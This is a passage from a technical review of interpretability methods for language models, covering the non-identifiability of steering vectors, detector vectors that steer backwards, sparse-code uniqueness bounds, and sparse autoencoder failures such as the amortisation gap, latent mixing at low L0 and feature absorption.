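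Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general argument. For a small push of strength $\alpha$, the model's outputs change approximately in proportion to the vector:

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

Here $o$ is the list of output scores, and the Jacobian $J$ is the table of how much each score changes with each entry of the activation. If some vector $n$ satisfies $Jn = 0$, then $J(v + n) = Jv$. Adding any multiple of $n$ to $v$ gives a different vector with the same effect on the outputs, so output tests can't establish which vector is right.

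This argument assumes that such an $n$ exists, and it may not. The Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, and it must map $n$ to zero for all of them. A language model also has many more output words than activation entries, so every direction may have some effect on the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath support the assumption by showing that Llama 3.1 8B's activations varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But they used 200 prompts, and a covariance matrix from 200 examples can't have more than 199 dimensions of variation, whatever the model. Later layers may also respond strongly to changes along a direction in which activations don't normally vary.

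In one study's main experiment, researchers added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. Classifiers rated the resulting texts. In each of the two models, the average difference in ratings from ordinary steering was about 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations, which is negligible by convention.

Although the added vectors didn't change the measured trait much, they changed the output substantially. When they were as long as the steering vector, they shifted the scores for the next word by 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as steering did.

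A trait score is a single number, and for small pushes it changes in proportion to $g \cdot v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $g$ is the score's gradient. Every vector with the same $g \cdot v$ has the same effect on the score, and fixing that value puts only one condition on the vector's 4,096 entries. Adding a random vector perpendicular to $v$ will usually change the score very little, even if the change isn't exactly zero, because the added vector usually has a small inner product with $g$. A very large number of vectors can therefore pass a steering test for formality, and they can have very different side effects.

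Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference of means with the main axis of variation in the same examples. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They take this as striking evidence that nearly opposite vectors can do the same thing. The difference would also be small if neither vector changed the sentiment much.

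### Detectors that steer backwards

Some vectors detect a concept well but suppress it when a researcher adds them to a model's activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found examples in three models and for five concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking. They worked with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens, and used the difference of means as each head's steering vector.

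One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B separated wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model steadily less likely to choose the wealth-seeking answer. The average effect was reversed, which is different from a vector working on most prompts and backfiring on a few.

A thermostat shows how this can happen. Its sensor measures the room's temperature accurately, but warming the sensor turns the heating off and makes the room colder. Similarly, a head may detect that a concept is already present and reduce its further expression. Since it is one of hundreds of heads, it can suppress a concept that the others together promote.

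Torop and colleagues didn't establish the mechanism, but they found a useful indicator of it. They added each vector and measured the response of later heads that also detect the concept. Ordinary vectors usually raised those heads' scores, and inverted vectors lowered them. The sign of the average response correctly classified 81% of 90 vectors as ordinary or inverted, without the model generating any text.

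Inference-time intervention is a popular method that steers the heads that best detect a concept. Reversing the vectors with a negative response improved its results in 27 of 30 experiments. In Gemma 3 12B, steering toward truthfulness with the standard method left the truthfulness score unchanged at 0.71, and steering away from it raised the score to 0.75. With the reversals, steering toward truthfulness gave a score of 0.82, and steering away gave 0.65.

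It is unclear how common inverted vectors are. Torop and colleagues picked the three vectors with the strongest reversed effects for each combination of model and concept, so their 45 examples show only that such vectors exist. The improvement from reversing signs suggests that inverted vectors are common enough to matter for this method.

### What a successful steering test proves

If adding a vector makes a model's answers more formal, and adding random vectors of the same length does not, the vector has a causal effect on formality at that layer, for those prompts and at those steering strengths. This evidence is enough for someone who only wants formal answers and has checked the side effects.

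A vector's label needs more support than a successful steering test, because a vector for a related concept could pass the same test. Marks and Tegmark's vector for likely versus unlikely text passed such a test for truth. To justify the label "truth", a researcher would need examples that are true but unlikely or false but likely, and would have to show that the vector changes the model's answers about truth in particular.

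Steering results are also weak evidence of whether the projection onto the vector measures the concept. The model may read the concept along another direction, as the small effect of the nervous vector on carelessness suggests. A vector with a reversed steering effect can still be a good detector, since the inverted vectors detected their concepts very well.

The warmth experiment shows how much a vector's label can depend on what a researcher measures. Subtracting the "sycophancy" vector lowered sycophancy by 39 percentage points and warmth by 35. A researcher who had tested only warmth would have had almost as much reason to call it a warmth vector.

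## Can sparse autoencoders separate concepts that projections mix?

Projection and least squares do not use the fact that nearly all concepts are absent from any given input. If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, the smallest set of directions that can be combined to reconstruct it may identify the right concepts, even where the pseudoinverse spreads weight over the whole list. Sparse autoencoders rely on this idea, but they only approximate the search for the smallest set, and they have to learn the directions from data.

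### When the shortest sum is unique

A list with more directions than dimensions allows infinitely many exact solutions, but Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images*, explain that the sparsest one, with the fewest nonzero strengths, can still be unique. A simple condition uses $\mu$, the largest cosine between any two directions on the list, ignoring its sign. If an activation is an exact sum of $k$ directions and

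$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

then no other sum of $k$ or fewer directions gives the same activation.

To see why, suppose two such sums did. Subtracting one from the other would leave a sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero. Take the direction with the largest coefficient. The others have to cancel it, and each can cancel at most a fraction $\mu$ of it, so there must be at least $1/\mu$ others. A sum that equals zero therefore needs at least $1 + 1/\mu$ directions, which is more than $2k$.

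For the triangle of directions 120 degrees apart, $\mu = 0.5$ and the limit is 1.5, so the condition covers one active concept. No condition could cover two, because A plus B is the same vector as minus C. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is about 0.1, which allows five active concepts. But a single pair with a cosine of 0.8 reduces the guarantee to one.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and the shortest sum is often unique well beyond the guaranteed limit. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the compressed-sensing formula suggests a limit in the hundreds. Two directions with a cosine of 0.8 don't make the sum ambiguous as long as no combination of other directions can reproduce them. But the guarantee assumes that the listed directions are correct and that the sum leaves no remainder.

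Trying every combination would take far too long. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gives a condition under which two faster methods find the right sum. Orthogonal matching pursuit repeatedly adds the direction that best matches the unexplained part of the activation and then refits all the strengths. Basis pursuit picks the exact solution with the smallest total of absolute strengths. The bound above is enough to satisfy the condition for both methods.

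### What one linear step cannot do

A sparse autoencoder doesn't run a search for each activation. It computes the strengths $f$ in one step and rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the learned directions. A latent is an entry of $f$ together with its direction. Training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$ while limiting the number of active latents, either with a penalty or by keeping only the largest entries of $f$.

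The encoder computes each latent with a fixed readout vector, which limits the codes it can produce. In the triangle, suppose that strengths can't be negative and that at most two of the three concepts are present. Every activation then has exactly one correct code, but the encoder can't always produce it. For latent A to equal 1 both when A is alone and when B is also present, its readout vector must give 0 on $v_B$. By the same argument, it must give 0 on $v_C$. Since the three directions add up to zero, the readout also gives 0 on $v_A$, so the latent can't respond to A at all.

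O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved more generally, in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, that a linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code if there are more concepts than dimensions and at least two can be active together. This holds even when compressed sensing guarantees that some method can recover them. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and training finds the best code for each activation.

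One test used artificial data with 16 concepts, 8 dimensions and 3 active concepts per input. When each method had to learn its own directions, an iterative solver's codes matched the true concept strengths over 10% better than a sparse autoencoder's.

The results for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, are less clear. O'Neill and colleagues had another language model label 500 latents from each method, then tested how well the labels predicted where the latents were active. The median F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.6 for both the sparse autoencoder and the solver, and 0.83 for an encoder with one extra hidden layer. They attribute the solver's result to poor tuning. A high score also shows only that a latent's activity can be predicted from its label, not that the latent matches a concept GPT-2 uses.

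### Too few active latents

Even a perfect solver would give misleading codes if the autoencoder had learned the wrong directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that an autoencoder learns wrong directions when a researcher allows too few latents to be active. Researchers usually treat the average number of active latents per input, called L0, as a matter of preference, trading sparser codes against more accurate reconstruction.

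The smallest experiment used five features with directions at right angles to each other in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was active 40% of the time, so inputs contained two active features on average. The first feature had a correlation of +0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct directions. The latents for the other four features each picked up a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another's features. When the correlations were −0.4, the four latents picked up a negative component instead. The latents did not mix features that were uncorrelated. Lower values of L0 made the mixing worse, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

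The true directions in this experiment don't overlap, but the autoencoder's learned directions do, because of co-occurrence in the data. The difference of means produces overlap in much the same way. The negative components may be the bigger problem in language, because most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" latent that has a negative component of "Harry Potter".

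In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an L0 of 5 damaged every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still gave the correct directions, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

### Why mixing lowers the loss

Training an autoencoder to reconstruct accurately can fail to correct these errors, because mixed directions can give a lower reconstruction error than the true ones. With an L0 of 5, the autoencoder with mixed directions had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one that used the true directions. Choosing between them by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore select the wrong autoencoder.

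A two-feature example from the same paper shows how this can happen. The features are "man" and "necktie", only men wear neckties, and only one latent may be active at a time. The true directions are at right angles, and the mixed latent points along $0.6\,v_{\text{man}} + 0.4\,v_{\text{tie}}$, scaled to length 1.

| Input | Share of inputs | Error with the true "man" latent | Error with the mixed latent |
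|---|---|---|---|
| Man without a necktie | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Man with a necktie | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The true latent reconstructs a man alone perfectly but misses the whole necktie when there is one. The mixed latent has a small error in both cases, but its average error is lower. With two latents, the autoencoder could reduce the error to zero by keeping one for "man" and pointing the other along the sum of the two directions. The second latent would then mean "man with a necktie".

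Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true directions are not even a local optimum when some inputs contain more features than the allowed number of latents. Tilting a latent by a small $\varepsilon$ toward a feature that the limit excludes reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to $\varepsilon$. It increases the error on other inputs only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error.

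The proof explains positive mixing but not negative mixing. It predicts positive mixing whenever two features sometimes occur together, even if they are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, which doesn't match the experiments. This is probably because the proof leaves out the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$. In a trained autoencoder, the bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so a latent needs to add only the difference from that average. This difference is positive for features that tend to occur with the latent's own feature and negative for features that tend to be absent when it is present.

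Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured mixing indirectly. If many latents absorb the same features, their directions should overlap more. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine between learned directions was lowest at the correct L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 classification tasks, probes that used only a few latents also performed best at an L0 near 200. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

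This is fairly good evidence that many sparse autoencoders are too sparse, but weaker evidence that 200 is the right L0. In one Gemma layer, the cosine curve is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out bad settings. The measure also penalizes overlap, although a model's true directions may overlap for related words. A single L0 may not suit every latent either. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

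### Feature absorption

Sparsity causes a different error when one concept implies another. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Each time "short" appears, both should be active. The autoencoder can save a latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent:

$$1 \cdot v_S + 1 \cdot v_{\text{short}} \;=\; 1 \cdot (v_S + v_{\text{short}})$$

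Both sides rebuild the activation equally well, but the right side uses one latent instead of two. The "starts with S" latent then does not activate on "short", although the activation contains its concept at full strength. Researchers call this feature absorption. If the true directions are at right angles, projecting the activation onto $v_S$ would give the correct score of 1, whereas the latent gives 0.

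*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main latent is active on 7 of 10 words starting with S and more specific latents cover the other three, which gives an absorption score of 30%. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a general latent for numbers can likewise stop responding to dates and percentages once those have their own latents. *HiPACE* (2026) also uses "absorption" for the reverse case, in which the autoencoder learns one direction for fruit instead of separate directions for apples, bananas and pears. It treats absorption as a competition between a shared code and separate codes, and tries to predict when the shared one is favored.

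Measuring absorption requires an independent way to tell that the missing concept is present. The test in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a linear probe for each first letter. It counts a case as full absorption if the letter's main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's projection onto the probe direction. Spelling suits this test because the labels are certain. A probe for a concept such as deception could have the same confounds as any other deception probe.

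Absorption doesn't explain every case where a latent fails to activate even though its concept is present. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a prompt switches off latents that were active before. The trends were broadly similar in autoencoders designed to prevent absorption, which suggests that absorption isn't the main cause. Interference between overlapping directions is also unlikely to explain the size of the effect, according to the paper. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that its concept is absent.

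### Splitting a steering vector

Some researchers apply sparse codes to concept vectors themselves. A difference of means can combine several concepts, and *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) presents Steering Vector Dissection, a method that aims to recover the separate concepts.

One method collects a model's activations on two sets of text, such as answers to medical research questions and answers to general instructions. For each token in the first set, it finds the token in the second set with the most similar activation and takes the difference between the two activations. This is meant to cancel what the tokens have in common and leave the difference in context. The method then trains a small sparse autoencoder, with 16 latents and about four active at a time, on these differences. The autoencoder has no decoder bias, so it rebuilds each difference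 purely as a sum of learned directions with non-negative strengths.

Next, they steer the model with each direction and ask a language model to describe how the answers changed. A direction passes the filter if language-model judges find its description relevant to the first set of texts, if the description matches the direction's effect on new instructions, and if the direction doesn't duplicate another. In one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, four medical directions passed. They represented cell signalling, treatment, research studies, and diseases with their complications.

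Hiramatsu and colleagues tested whether each direction had a single meaning by steering the model on 128 other instructions, having a judge name the main concept added to each answer, and measuring how similar the names were. For the medical texts, the average similarity was 0.33 to 0.46 for the directions that passed and 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference of means. Across two datasets, two models and two layers per model, the new directions had higher average similarity in seven of eight cases. In the exception, the difference of means happened to represent one narrow topic.

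The controls show that sparsity deserves only part of the credit.

| Source of directions | Candidates | Passed the filter | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 128 | 36 | 0.29–0.55 |
| Singular value decomposition | 256 | 29 | 0.33–0.55 |
| Randomly chosen differences | 128 | 13 | 0.19–0.55 |

Singular value decomposition finds perpendicular axes that account for most of the variation, and it doesn't require sparsity. Its directions scored higher than the autoencoder's in five of the eight cases. After filtering, even random differences usually scored higher than the difference of means, because the filter selects directions with a consistent effect. The autoencoder had a clearer advantage in the number and detail of the concepts. When Hiramatsu and colleagues increased its size from 16 to 128 latents in one setting, the number that passed the filter rose from 7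 to 33, while the number from singular value decomposition rose only from 7 to 11.

This method learns only 16 directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the directions can all be linearly independent. If they are, least squares gives unique strengths for them, and sparse recovery isn't needed. The method instead uses sparsity to choose which 16 directions to learn.

The best evidence that the parts matter to the model comes from a second dataset, which contrasts unsafe answers with safe ones. Some parts of the "unsafe" vector turned out to represent refusing a request. Removing one of these parts changed the model's behaviour as expected in the earlier of the two layers, but had little or no effect in the later one. Hiramatsu and colleagues don't claim that their decomposition is the only correct one. Another random starting point gave similar but not identical concepts, and they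 had no human labels to check the judges' descriptions against.

### A dictionary with 40,000 words

An earlier method, *PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024), chose its concepts before computing their directions. It took 40,000 common English words, had GPT-4 write about 30 short scenarios for each, and computed a direction for each word from a model's activations on that word's scenarios. GPT-4 then marked which concepts were undesirable for a given task, such as avoiding toxic answers.

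While the model runs, PaCE writes each activation as a sparse sum of these directions plus a remainder. It then sets the strengths of the undesirable concepts to zero and rebuilds the activation, keeping the remainder because it may contain grammar and other useful information.

Luo and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the phrase "red apple". Suppose the directions for "red" and "apple" have a cosine of 0.3 and the activation contains both at strength 1. Projecting out "red" subtracts 1.3 units of its direction, 0.3 of which come from "apple". Solving for both strengths first gives "red" a strength of 1, and subtracting only that amount leaves "apple" intact.

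In LLaMA-2 13B, PaCE made answers safer than the other methods did in all nine categories of harmful request. But PaCE removed up to 50 concepts, while the other activation-editing methods removed a single "harmful" direction. In the 7B model, the safety score rose from 50.2 to 76.5 as Luo and colleagues added parts of the method one at a time. Removing the top 50 concepts produced the largest gain, 11.4 points, and switching to a dictionary of 10,000 concepts added 7.4. These results are stronger evidence that the whole procedure works than that its sparse codes are accurate.

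The condition for unique codes is of little use for PaCE because the dictionary contains near-synonyms. If two of its directions have a cosine of 0.9, the condition guarantees a unique code only when a single concept is active. PaCE uses the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and, like ridge, tends to split weight among similar words. PaCE may therefore remove only part of a concept if GPT-4 marks only one of two near-synonyms as undesirable.

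### When the label is wrong

PaCE assumes that its 40,000 words cover the relevant concepts and that each direction represents its word. A direction for "kill" estimated mainly from violent scenes will also contain violence, even though a phrase like "killing time" isn't violent. Luo and colleagues argue that a sparse code would represent this phrase with "spend" and "time" instead. That is plausible, but it depends on those two directions being less mixed with other concepts than the one for "kill".

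A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels. The method is based on the assumptions that activations are sums of a few directions and that the sparsest description is the right one, but absorption and mixing show that the sparsest description can be wrong. After training, a person or a language model has to name each latent, usually by reading the texts where it is most active, and can again confuse one concept with another.

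Suppose a latent responds to any answer that disobeys an instruction. If the examples that activate it most are all lies told despite instructions to be honest, an annotator will reasonably label it "deception". A truthful answer that breaks a formatting rule will then get a high "deception" score, as it did with some of the deception probes. The score would measure disobedience rather than deception even if the code were exact and every direction were at right angles to the others.

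The annotator could catch this mistake by using examples that cover every combination of truth and obedience. Reading more of the top examples might not help, since they could all share the same coincidence. Even a correct label doesn't show what a latent does inside the model. Finding that out requires a removal test like the one on the truth probe in Gemma 2 9B.
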